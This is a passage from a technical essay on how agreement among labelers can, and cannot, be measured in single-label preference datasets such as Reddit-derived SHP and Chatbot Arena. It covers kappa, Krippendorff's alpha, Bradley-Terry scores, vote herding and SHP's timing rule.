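# Measuring agreement in preference data from Reddit upvotes and Chatbot Arena votes

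## What agreement means and why it normally needs repeated labels

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one people liked better. Developers of language models use these pairs for training and ranking. For training, they fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, so that the preferred response in each pair gets the higher number. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. For ranking, they combine the wins and losses from many people's comparisons of answers from many chatbots.

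In a planned annotation project, the organizers can show the same pair to several people and count how often their answers match. Two well-known public sources of preference data don't provide this count. One is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which takes its pairs from Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to its dataset card, SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and each label favors the comment with the higher score, provided that comment was not posted earlier than the other. The card describes these labels as collective preferences. Each label combines the votes of however many people voted, and no single voter may have compared the two comments.

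Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site is now called Arena, as Nathan Lambert mentions in *Lecture 8* of his course on language-model training. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had received around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024. Each visitor votes on answers to their own prompt, and nobody else votes on the same two answers.

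Both sources are large, but each pair has exactly one label. That makes it hard to measure how far people agree about these responses, because statisticians normally define agreement using repeated labels for the same pair.

### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the probability that two independent labels on the same preference pair name the same winner. Suppose a fraction p of all possible labelers would choose response A over response B, and draw two of them at random. Both choose A with probability p × p. Both choose B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So:

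agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If labelers split evenly (p = 0.5), two of them match 50% of the time, as often as two coin flips would. At p = 0.7 the rate is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Two voters drawn from an electorate split 70–30 would therefore match only eight percentage points more often than two coin flips, even though that split would be a landslide in an election.

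The formula applies to one pair at a time, and putting an average p into it gives the wrong answer for a whole dataset. If half the pairs in a dataset split labelers 50–50 and the other half split them 90–10 in favor of A, the average p is 0.7, for which the formula gives 58%. The true average agreement rate is halfway between 50% and 82%, or 66%. Easy pairs raise agreement more than contested pairs lower it, so the average rate depends on the mix of easy and contested pairs.

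One label on a pair gives almost no information about p for that pair. A vote for A rules out only p = 0. Two labels per pair are still too few to determine p for each pair, but over many pairs, the share on which the two labels match is a direct estimate of the average agreement rate. A few hundred randomly chosen pairs are enough for a decent estimate. With 400, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

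### Correcting for chance

A raw agreement rate overstates meaningful agreement when labelers give the same answer most of the time. Two people who always pick the longer response, or always pick the one on the left, will agree every time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the usual correction for two labelers. It compares their agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label.

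Suppose two people each label the same 100 pairs:

| | Labeler 2 picks the first response | Labeler 2 picks the second response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 picks the first response | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Labeler 1 picks the second response | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They match on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.75. Labeler 1 picks the first response 60% of the time and labeler 2 picks it 55% of the time. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would still match on 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51 of the pairs. Kappa is the gain over luck divided by the largest gain possible:

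kappa = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would give.

Correcting for chance can reduce a very high agreement score to zero. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly zero, because someone who accepts everything will match someone who accepts nearly everything whether or not either of them is paying attention. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that they were careful, though it doesn't show that they were careless either.

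Preference labels are rarely skewed toward one position, because whoever builds the dataset can shuffle which response comes first. SHP uses a shuffled order, and its labels split roughly 50–50. With an even split, chance alone gives 50% agreement, and kappa equals twice the agreement rate minus one. A pair type with 58% agreement then has a kappa of 0.16, and one with 82% has a kappa of 0.64.

Krippendorff's alpha is the standard measure of agreement when there are more than two labelers or some labels are missing. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from labels that share an item with at least one other label. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example with four observers and twelve items. Seven of the 48 possible values are missing, which leaves 41. The twelfth item has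 a value from only one observer. That value "affords no comparisons", so it is dropped, and the alpha of 0.743 is calculated from the other 40.

If every item in a dataset had only one label, like the twelfth item, every value would drop out. Alpha would be undefined because there would be no observed or expected disagreement. Kappa has the same problem. If we knew only the totals from the table above, 60 and 55, and not the four cells in the middle, there could be anywhere from 15 to 95 matches, and kappa could be anywhere from about −0.73 to 0.90. The cells contain the information about agreement, and filling them requires repeat labels, meaning further labels on the same pair.

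At least some pairs need repeated labels, but a random subset is enough because alpha can handle missing labels. In computational linguistics, which relies on hand-labeled text, *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) states the underlying assumption that data are reliable if the people who labeled them can be shown to agree. Nobody can test this on SHP or Chatbot Arena without collecting more labels, so whether they meet this standard is unknown.

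### Agreement, self-consistency and correctness

Two labels for the same item measure agreement between people if different people gave them, or self-consistency if one person gave them on different days, but neither measures whether the label is right.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use ideas from survey research and psychometrics to distinguish the reasons labels vary. They treat a label as a measurement that can contain error because the item is hard, because the labeler has a lasting tendency (such as less expertise or a stricter standard), or because the labeler was tired or distracted at that moment. For subjective tasks, they add that labels may also vary because people have different settled views of the right label, which they don't count as error.

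Their examples show how little agreement has to do with correctness. In one, an ambiguous factual claim leads two annotators to make the same mistake, so they agree perfectly on a wrong label. In another, two people judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One calls it offensive both times, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and each stands by that judgment on later review. Their agreement is zero, though neither has made a mistake.

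Both situations can arise with preference labels. Two readers may well both choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one, and according to Stanford's card for SHP, the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. In other cases there is no fact to get right, as in Lambert's example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. High agreement there would show that tastes coincide, and it's hard to see what calling the shared choice "correct" would add.

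People do not always repeat their own preference judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on personal information. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same response pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 34 of 46 (74%) where the first judgment had been "much better" and 17 of 29 (59%) where it had been "slightly better". These percentages are imprecise, because 75 comparisons give a margin of error of more than ten points, and the margin is wider still after allowing for their coming from only ten people. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some of the mismatches may be people choosing that option the second time rather than reversing their preference. The result is still relevant to Chatbot Arena because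 the participants were judging answers to their own queries, which is as close as a paid study gets to the position of an Arena visitor.

Self-consistency also limits agreement between people. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that on any given pair, two different people disagree at least as often as one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, as long as repeated answers are independent apart from that person's stable leanings. Any gap between the two rates comes from persistent disagreement, in which people hold different preferences and keep them. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent would break the independence condition, which is one reason to leave days between the two sessions.

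Separating these sources requires several people per item and a second round. Chew and colleagues tried their scheme on 500 items from a task where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labeled every item, and two months later the same four reviewed the pooled labels and explanations. Differences between items accounted for the most variation in error (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), followed by differences between labelers (0.30) and rounds (0.22). The task has little to do with preferences, so these proportions may not carry over to preference data.

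### One score per option

Reward models and chatbot rankings get by without repeat labels because they rest on a different piece of statistics. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a single score s and ties the scores to the probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The log-odds of A beating B equal the difference between their scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.85 in its favor gives 70%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. In a reward model, the options are responses to a prompt, and training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the labels people gave. Chiang and colleagues apply the same formula to whole chatbots, so each chatbot has one score for its answers to all prompts. In both cases, each label adjusts scores that many other labels also affect, so no pair needs to be labeled twice.

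The formula has no term for the person choosing. If we read it as a description of individuals, everyone has the same probability of picking A, and disagreement is chance variation around a shared gap. A gap of 0.85 would then mean that each person picks A 70% of the time. But the same gap also fits a population in which 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. Two strangers agree 58% of the time in both populations, but one person asked twice gives the same answer 58% of the time in the first and every time in the second. Lambert makes a broader version of this point, listing the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface they used among the things a reward model compresses into one number.

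Once there are three options, the single scale makes predictions that can be wrong. Suppose 70% of people firmly rank A above B above C, and the other 30% firmly hold the reverse order. A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, because it adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C. But A actually beats C 70% of the time, because the same 30% of people dissent on every comparison.

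When every pair has just one label, one can still estimate the agreement rate by putting the probability p from a fitted model into p² + (1 − p)². The estimate may sometimes be reasonable, but it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the votes, and there is no second label to check it against.

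## How SHP infers a preference from scores and posting times

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues, who created SHP, infer each label from Reddit's scores and posting times. They pair two replies to the same post only when the later one has the higher score.

SHP infers a preference between two comments only when the later one has the higher score. Early comments tend to collect more votes because they are there longer, so if an early comment has the higher score, readers may have liked it more, or more of them may just have seen it. A later comment has less time to collect votes, so if it still scores higher, SHP infers that readers preferred it.

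### The conditions for entering SHP

A comment's Reddit score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. According to Stanford's dataset card, both comments in a pair need a score of at least 2, and neither can come from a moderator, a deleted account or the author of the post. The post must be text rather than a link, have a score of at least 10, date from before 2023, and have no edits or adult content. SHP includes at most 50 comments from each post so that a few huge threads don't dominate, though 50 comments can still form 1,225 pairs.

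SHP's method of finding posts favors popular threads. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of any subreddit (a forum on one subject), so SHP's creators started from those and searched for 25 similar posts to each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value answers for being helpful. r/AskEngineers supplied 62,888 pairs, while r/AskSocialScience supplied only 3,041.

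The SHP dataset card contradicts itself about the most important condition, the order in which the two comments were posted. Its numbered criteria allow a preference for comment A over comment B only if A was "written no later than B", which is backwards. Elsewhere, the card says that no preference can be inferred when the earlier comment has the higher score. It also defines the field seconds_difference as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other one, and notes that this is never negative. SHP-2, a larger successor that adds answers from Stack Exchange, has the same field, and the lowest value listed for it is zero. The numbered criterion is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and the preferred comment is the later one, or one posted in the same second. Anyone with the files can confirm this because every row includes both posting times.

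### Reddit scores without posting times

Researchers had already trained models on Reddit scores without using posting times. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how the AI company Anthropic built 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit. For each post, the researchers sampled two chains of comments that differed only in the final comment, and labeled the chain whose final comment had more upvotes as better. They removed deleted comments and bots and used only subreddits they considered high quality, but the paper mentions no condition on when the comments were posted. Some of the labels may therefore reflect only which comment came first.

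Such errors probably mattered less for their purpose. They trained the model first on the Reddit pairs and then on much smaller sets of more specific comparisons, which could correct some of what it had learned from Reddit. They even found that it helped to weaken the comparison, by teaching the model separately to mark the winner as good and the loser as bad rather than teaching it that one comment beat the other. On average, this improved accuracy after the second stage by about five percentage points with 500 pairs and two points with 5,000. They suggest that a model trained on a detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the next dataset ranks things differently.

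SHP's labels are meant for training reward models and evaluating generated text, with no second stage to correct them, so it matters more whether a higher score shows that people preferred the comment.

### The assumptions behind the rule

The inference depends on four assumptions:

1. At least as many people see the earlier comment as see the later one.
2. A larger audience raises a comment's score.
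3. People who see a comment vote according to how helpful it is.
4. The two comments have similar audiences.

A little algebra shows how these fit together. Let V be the number of people who see a comment, and let r be its net votes per view, meaning upvotes minus downvotes, divided by V. Then:

Reddit score = 1 + V × r

If both comments have a positive r, and the later one has a higher score with no more views than the earlier one, then the later one must have a higher r. If votes reflect helpfulness and the two comments have similar audiences, the comment with the higher r is more helpful.

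The minimum score of 2 guarantees that r is positive. Without it, the inference could fail for unpopular comments, whose scores fall as more people see them. For example, a comment with 10 viewers and two net downvotes has a higher score than one with 100 viewers and five net downvotes, even though the first comment received more net downvotes per viewer.

The table gives two invented pairs. SHP would label the later comment as preferred in both.

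| | Views | Upvotes | Downvotes | Reddit score | Net votes per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, earlier comment | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 31 | 3 |
| Pair 1, later comment | 400 | 50 | 6 | 45 | 11 |
| Pair 2, earlier comment | 200 | 30 | 2 | 29 | 14 |
| Pair 2, later comment | 2,000 | 90 | 10 | 81 | 4 |

The label for pair 1 is right, and readers preferred the later comment by even more than the scores suggest. In pair 2, the later comment has almost three times the score only because ten times as many people saw it, so the label is wrong.

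SHP includes scores but not views, so these two cases look alike in the data. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, describes the same difficulty with articles shared on Reddit, where one with five votes may have had five viewers or 500. Even page visit counts wouldn't settle it, because items at the top of the page get more attention than items at the bottom.

### Who sees which comment

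People who open a thread before the later comment appears can see only the earlier one, and people who open it afterward can see both. If everyone read the whole thread, the earlier comment would always have the larger audience. A sudden surge of visitors wouldn't change this, because they would see either both comments or only the earlier one.

But most people don't read all of a long thread. Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit's default order, called "best", sorts replies to the same post or comment by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes, highest first. Reddit also shows only the top 200 comments by default, and popular posts can have thousands. A later comment can therefore move above an earlier one. If the post then reaches Reddit's front page, the later comment may get most of the new readers, as in pair 2. Since SHP draws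 on popular threads, this could happen fairly often.

Stoddard shows how much position can affect an article's score on Hacker News, a similar site for technology links. He selected articles that entered its main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission, so their starting position depended on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Those that started on the first page reached a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

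On Reddit, earlier comments usually benefit from their position on the page. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) studied more than three million comments that replied directly to posts in 11 mental health subreddits. They compared each comment's share of the upvotes with a simulation in which votes arrive at a steady rate and each goes to a random comment among those already posted. Early comments do well in the simulation because they can collect votes for longer, but they did even better on Reddit. Ye and colleagues think this is because early comments tend to rank higher and so get more readers and votes. Reddit also breaks ties in favor of the earlier comment. Some of the gap could simply be because real visitors probably arrive mostly in the first few hours rather than at a steady rate.

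These results support the assumption that earlier comments usually have larger audiences. The later comment also has to rise from a lower position, which makes pair 2 less likely than it might seem. Still, "best" ranks by a ratio, and one or two more votes can change that ratio a lot when a comment has only a few. A comment could reach the top by luck and stay there as many more readers arrive.

It is possible to correct for position if someone records votes as they come in. Stoddard collected votes and positions for articles every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014. His basic model assumes:

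expected votes in an interval = exp(position effect + article quality)

Under this formula, moving to a better position multiplies every article's expected votes by the same factor. He then added terms for the article's age and displayed score. He defines an article's "quality" as the score it would get if the same number of randomly chosen users saw each article and could not tell how others had voted. He tested the method on data from a music website where some visitors had seen songs in random order and found that it recovered the songs' underlying appeal well.

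Stoddard found that popularity on Reddit tracked this estimated quality more closely than he had expected. That is encouraging for SHP, but his data cover articles, not comments. His correction also can't be applied to SHP, because SHP has one final score per comment and no history of positions or votes.

### How one vote affects the next

Reddit displays scores, so people can see how others have voted before they vote themselves. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on whether this changes their votes, run on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Comments received an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

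The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. It raised the final rating by 25% on average and made a very high rating 30% more likely. The artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but other people also corrected it with upvotes, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

An extra vote could raise a comment's rating by changing people's opinions or by drawing in more voters. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team could separate these possibilities because they observed the same users repeatedly. The artificial votes led more people to vote, but there was little evidence that they drew in a different kind of person. They also changed how often people within the same group of users chose an upvote, so Taylor and his coauthors conclude that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect. Comment position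 can't explain the effect, because the site sorted comments by how recent they were.

It's uncertain how far this herding carries over to SHP's subjects. The herding appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, information technology, general news or "fun" stories. Questions about baking or engine repair may be more like the subjects where it did not appear.

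Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit in 2013 and 2014. Every two minutes, a program found the newest comment on a fast-rising post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. They recorded the final score four days later and removed the effect of their own vote. Their table of sample sizes lists 96,486 comments, although their introduction gives 128,316.

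A single downvote reduced a comment's final score by 37.4% on average. A single upvote did not significantly raise the average, though tests comparing the whole distribution of scores did show a difference. These results are nearly the reverse of what Muchnik and colleagues found. Glenski and Weninger suspect that one downvote was often enough to push a comment out of the 200 visible in a large thread, but they could not check because they had not recorded each comment's position. The averages are also unreliable because a few comments with very high scores can shift them a lot.

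For SHP, I would give the Reddit experiment more weight than the larger literature on herding suggests, because it was run on the same site with the same kind of ranking.

An SHP label can be wrong because a single stray downvote can keep a good early comment's score low, allowing a weaker later comment to outscore it and be recorded as preferred. Herding on upvotes, where it occurs, tends to make the rule more conservative, because the earlier comment displays a score first and the later one must also overcome that advantage.

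Herding also makes agreement harder to measure, whichever comment it helps. The agreement rate is meant to compare independent labels, but people who can see the running total don't vote independently.

### What people vote for, and who votes

People can upvote a comment for reasons other than its helpfulness. In an example from SHP's dataset card, someone asks how to take raspberries apart down to the individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme. The other explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks, which doesn't help with the task, but it received enough upvotes to enter SHP.

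Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the comments they studied on seven qualities, including relevance, clarity and empathy. The correlation between a comment's average rating and its upvote rank had a magnitude of only about 0.08. This is weak evidence about SHP, because GPT-4's empathy ratings in a mental health forum may have little to do with what makes a cooking answer useful. But it suggests that votes can be a poor guide to quality in at least some subreddits.

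*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. Such a small group needn't bias the comparison between two comments if the same kinds of people vote on both, but it can if different kinds of people vote on each. For example, regulars in an engineering forum might favor a careful early answer, and then visitors from the front page might vote for a funny later one. SHP has no information about individual voters, so nobody can use it to check how often this happens.

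To deter spammers, Reddit also distorts some of the vote counts it displays, a practice known as vote fuzzing. Stoddard had to transform his upvote and downvote counts extensively because of it. During Glenski and Weninger's experiment, Reddit said that the difference between a post's upvotes and downvotes was accurate, and as far as they knew, comment scores were not fuzzed in the same way. In July 2014, Reddit replaced its vote totals with a points system that Glenski and Weninger call "semi-accurate". Its administrators said the rankings were accurate, but not necessarily the scores. An error of a point or two could reverse a label when the scores are 3 and 2, but not when they are 300 and 100.

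### The pairs that SHP leaves out

SHP drops every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher, so the preferred comment in its pairs is never the earlier one. If readers would prefer the earlier comment in a fair comparison, the pair is either missing from SHP or mislabeled.

SHP assumes that the earlier comment had the larger audience, and this assumption can fail more often among the pairs it keeps than among all pairs. Suppose that in 90 of 100 pairs the earlier comment has the larger audience, and the later one wins 20% of the time. In the other 10, the later comment has the larger audience and wins 70% of the time. SHP keeps the pairs that the later comment wins, which are 18 of the first kind and 7 of the second. The assumption therefore fails for 10% of all the pairs but for 28% of those that SHP keeps. These numbers are invented, but the share will rise whenever a larger audience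 helps the later comment win. Evidence that early comments usually have an advantage is therefore weaker support for SHP than it may seem.

Later comments may also differ in their text. Ye and colleagues found that comments from the first half hour were rated lower in quality than those from the next half hour. This gives some support to SHP's labels, since the later comment may often be better. But a reward model could also learn to favor incidental signs that a comment was posted late, such as references to earlier answers. Shuffling the order of the comments in the data doesn't remove those signs.

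The pairs SHP keeps are not a representative sample of Reddit comment pairs, which makes it harder to measure agreement. When readers like two comments about equally, the earlier one will usually score higher because of its head start, and SHP excludes the pair. A pair is more likely to be kept when the later comment is much better, so people might agree more often on SHP's pairs than on Reddit pairs in general. But SHP also keeps some pairs because the later comment happened to appear in a favorable position, and we can't tell from the dataset how many.

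### The creators' defense

The SHP card acknowledges that, because of herding, its labels are not necessarily what they would be if people voted on each comment independently, and it credits Stoddard with pointing this out. It says it is unclear whether herding changes people's preferences temporarily or permanently. The card claims only that SHP reflects collective preferences, and warns that models trained on it may not carry over to settings where people vote without seeing scores or after talking to one another.

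This is a reasonable answer to the objection about herding. A comment can be a community's favorite even if people influenced each other's votes, just as a book can be popular even if many people bought it because it was on a bestseller list. It is a weaker answer to the objection about exposure. If most voters saw only the later comment, its higher score doesn't show that they preferred it to the earlier one, individually or as a group.

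## What a Reddit score margin says about agreement

Even when an SHP label names the comment that most readers prefer, it doesn't show how many of them prefer it. A larger score margin probably goes with wider agreement to some extent, but the link is loose because Reddit users vote on comments one at a time and SHP includes only the totals. The scores alone therefore don't establish that nearly everyone prefers a comment with a score of 200 to one with a score of 10, or that readers are more divided over a pair with scores of 12 and 10.

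### Voting for a comment is not choosing between two

Imagine 100 readers who all see two comments and either upvote each one or leave it alone. Comment A gets 60 upvotes and comment B gets 40. Each comment starts with 1 point, so their Reddit scores are 61 and 41. Many different sets of preferences could produce these scores.

Suppose 100 readers see two comments, and A gets 60 upvotes while B gets 40. If 60 readers upvoted only A and 40 upvoted only B, then 60% prefer A, and two randomly chosen readers agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. But the same scores may mean that 40 readers upvoted both comments, 20 upvoted only A, and 40 upvoted neither. In that case, all 20 readers who voted differently on the two comments favored A, and the votes of the other 80 don't show which they would pick. Agreement is 100% if all 80 would pick A, but if they would all pick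 B, then B would win a direct vote by 80 to 20 despite its lower score.

In this example, everyone saw both comments and voted honestly, without being influenced by earlier votes. Even so, the scores don't determine the agreement rate, or even which comment most readers prefer.

### Dissent disappears from a net score

A Reddit score also combines upvotes and downvotes into one number. A comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 11, and so does a comment with 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Everyone who voted on the first comment upvoted it, but only 52% of voters upvoted the second.

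A comment's score and the percentage of its votes that were upvotes would be enough to estimate how many upvotes and downvotes it received, but SHP doesn't include that percentage for comments. Its upvote_ratio field gives the percentage for the post, according to Stanford's dataset card. That shows how people received the question, which has little to do with whether they agreed about the answers.

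### The score ratio

SHP records the margin as a score ratio, the preferred comment's Reddit score divided by the other comment's score. According to the dataset card, a higher ratio suggests that readers hold the preference more strongly. Since strong preferences are easier to predict, the card recommends plotting a model's accuracy against the score ratio instead of reporting a single figure.

The creators also found the ratio useful for choosing training data. They trained a language model to predict preferences in r/AskCulinary, a cooking forum, using only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 and at most five pairs from each post. Compared with training on more of the data, this improved accuracy on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, and they saw "no real downsides" at higher ratios. Because they applied both restrictions together, the limit of five pairs may account for some of the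 improvement.

This result suggests that labels with small ratios are noisier, which could be because readers are divided over these pairs and agreement is low. Or readers may largely agree, but a few stray votes or a difference in audience decided which comment scored higher. We can't tell which explanation is right from the ratio, or from the benefit of filtering, which would be similar in both cases.

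The ratio also ignores the number of votes. Scores of 4 and 2 have the same ratio as 400 and 200, but two more upvotes for the losing comment would tie the first pair and barely change the second. Even when scores are large, unequal audiences can make the ratio misleading. Of the two invented pairs in the previous section, the correctly labeled one had scores of 45 and 31, a ratio of about 1.5, and the mislabeled one had scores of 81 and 29, a ratio of 2.8. Filtering for ratios of at least 2 would have kept the mislabeled pair and removed the correctly labeled one.

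### Turning scores into probabilities

In *VPO*, Cho, Park and Lee (2024) propose Vote-based Preference Optimization, which uses the size of the margin and the number of votes together. The usual training methods treat every label as certain, teaching a model that the preferred response wins with probability 1. Their version estimates that probability from the votes.

Let θ be the probability that a person prefers the first response. Before seeing any votes, the method assumes that θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetrical around 0.5. It then treats v₁ votes for the first response and v₂ for the second as independent choices between the two, so the likelihood of the votes is proportional to:

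θ^v₁ × (1 − θ)^v₂

Combining the two gives a Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c) distribution, and the method uses its mean as the training target:

target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c works like adding c imaginary votes to each side, which keeps a few real votes from producing an extreme target. Cho and colleagues set c to 1.

Their example from SHP is a thread about whether to reduce the sugar in recipes, where four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. The last column below gives p² + (1 − p)² for each of their targets p.

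| Scores | Score ratio | Target | Agreement rate if the target is the true p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 11.2 | 0.91 | 84% |
| 14 and 9 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 15 and 14 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 50% |

(Allowing for uncertainty about p would raise the last two agreement rates by about two points.)

If these targets were right, even moderate agreement would require a large score ratio. With many votes, a ratio of 2 gives a target of about two-thirds and an agreement rate of only 56%. Reaching 82% would take a ratio of about 9. The cutoff of 2 that helped the SHP model would include pairs on which people agree only slightly more often than chance.

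But there is little reason to think the targets are right for Reddit. The formula suits a project where several people each look at both responses and choose one. Cho and colleagues apply it to SHP by entering the Reddit scores directly as v₁ and v₂. This counts a comment with 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes as having 11 votes in its favor and none against. It treats someone who upvoted both comments as two people who disagreed. It also assumes that votes are independent, which herding makes doubtful.

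Differences in audience size can push the target close to 0 or 1 even when viewers like two comments equally. Suppose 1,000 people see one comment and 100 see another, and each comment gets one net upvote for every ten viewers. Their scores are 101 and 11, so the target is 102/114, or 0.89, and the model is trained to predict that 89% of people prefer the first comment.

Cho and colleagues found that their vote-based targets could improve training. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with the same model's answers from before preference training. LLaMA 7B, a small language model, won 42% of comparisons on SHP prompts and 33% on a separate set of prompts when trained with the standard method, and 52% and 55% when trained with the vote-based targets.

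Much of that gain may have come from making the labels less certain, regardless of the votes. Another method, which assumes the same 30% chance of error in every label, won 48% and 52%. The vote-based targets did only three or four points better, with standard deviations of around two points. With another model, Pythia 2.8B, the vote-based targets beat the standard method by about one point or less, although the fixed 30% error rate did worse than both. These results are some evidence that scores help identify which labels to trust, but not that a target of 0.6 means 60% of people prefer the first comment, because nobody in the study asked people to choose.

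### Why there are no preference cycles

Another way to look for disagreement without repeat labels is to search for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Three people can produce a cycle even if each has a consistent ranking. If they rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A dataset of separate majority votes could therefore contain cycles that come from real differences in taste.

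SHP can't contain preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each comment has one score and every label on a post follows the order of those scores. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. The timing rule doesn't change this, because if A is no earlier than B and B is no earlier than C, then A is no earlier than C. The pair A and C therefore also qualifies for SHP, and its label follows from the other two.

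A search of SHP for cycles would find none even if Reddit users' preferences were full of them, so finding none doesn't show that users share a consistent ranking.

The same limitation affects the probabilities in Vote-based Preference Optimization. Without the imaginary votes, the target is v₁ / (v₁ + v₂), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with s equal to the logarithm of each comment's Reddit score. If the same minority of readers disagreed with the majority on every pair, this formula would exaggerate the top comment's lead over the bottom one, as any Bradley-Terry model would, and no one could detect the error from the scores.

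### 1,225 pairs from 50 scores

A post with 50 comments can supply up to 1,225 pairs, but all of them come from the same 50 scores. It reaches that maximum only if every comment outscores all those posted before it. If scores were unrelated to posting times, about half of those 1,225 pairs would qualify.

An error in one score can affect many labels. A comment that reaches the top of a thread by luck could be the wrong winner in as many as 49 pairs, each with a large score ratio. These pairs would look like independent evidence of a strong preference, but they all depend on the same lucky score.

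SHP often uses the same comment in more than one pair, and the creators warn that this makes it easy for a model to overfit. In r/AskEngineers, each post supplies at least eight pairs on average. The creators put all the pairs from a post in the same part of the data, so a model can't train on some and be tested on others. Treating all the pairs as independent would make results look far more precise than they are, so a margin of error should be calculated with the post as the unit, for example by repeatedly resampling whole posts, or with just one pair from each post.

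### Votes from identifiable users

Individual votes would be much more informative than totals. If someone upvoted one comment and downvoted another in the same thread, that would be reasonable evidence that they preferred the first, and comparing several such people would give an estimate of agreement.

Some individual users' votes are public because Reddit has let users choose to display their voting history. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts in 18 subreddits to build a system that predicts which posts particular users will upvote. These votes are on posts, so they can't supply the missing votes on SHP's comments, but they show what an analysis of individual votes might find.

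Downvotes make up 26% of the votes in these data, so dissent is fairly common. If comments attracted downvotes at that rate, a score of 11 would typically represent about 15 upvotes and 5 downvotes. Because most votes are upvotes, two unrelated votes would match about 62% of the time by chance, and a raw agreement rate would need correcting for this.

He and colleagues don't report how often two voters agreed about the same post, but they compare two ways of predicting a vote. On test data with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, a model that predicted the majority's vote was right 66% of the time. Their full model, which also accounts for who is voting, was right 82% of the time, and it did about equally well when the voter was in the minority. This suggests that at least some of the dissent is persistent disagreement rather than carelessness. Converting these accuracies into an agreement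 rate is a separate problem.

The sample may exaggerate how divided people are on SHP's subjects, because more than half the votes are from r/politics and the other subreddits include r/Conservative and r/Liberal. People probably disagree less predictably about subjects such as baking.

An agreement rate calculated from pairs of votes on the same post would also mainly describe very active users who chose to make their votes public. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. If they voted on the same mix of posts as everyone else, both votes would come from this group in about 74% of pairs. Counting each user equally would help, but many users voted too rarely to reveal much.

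### Asking people to judge the pairs again

The most direct check would be to show people pairs of SHP comments, without scores or posting times, and ask which they prefer. Stanford's card reports no such check, and no later study appears to have done one. The closest studies use other samples of Reddit writing, and each omits something important.

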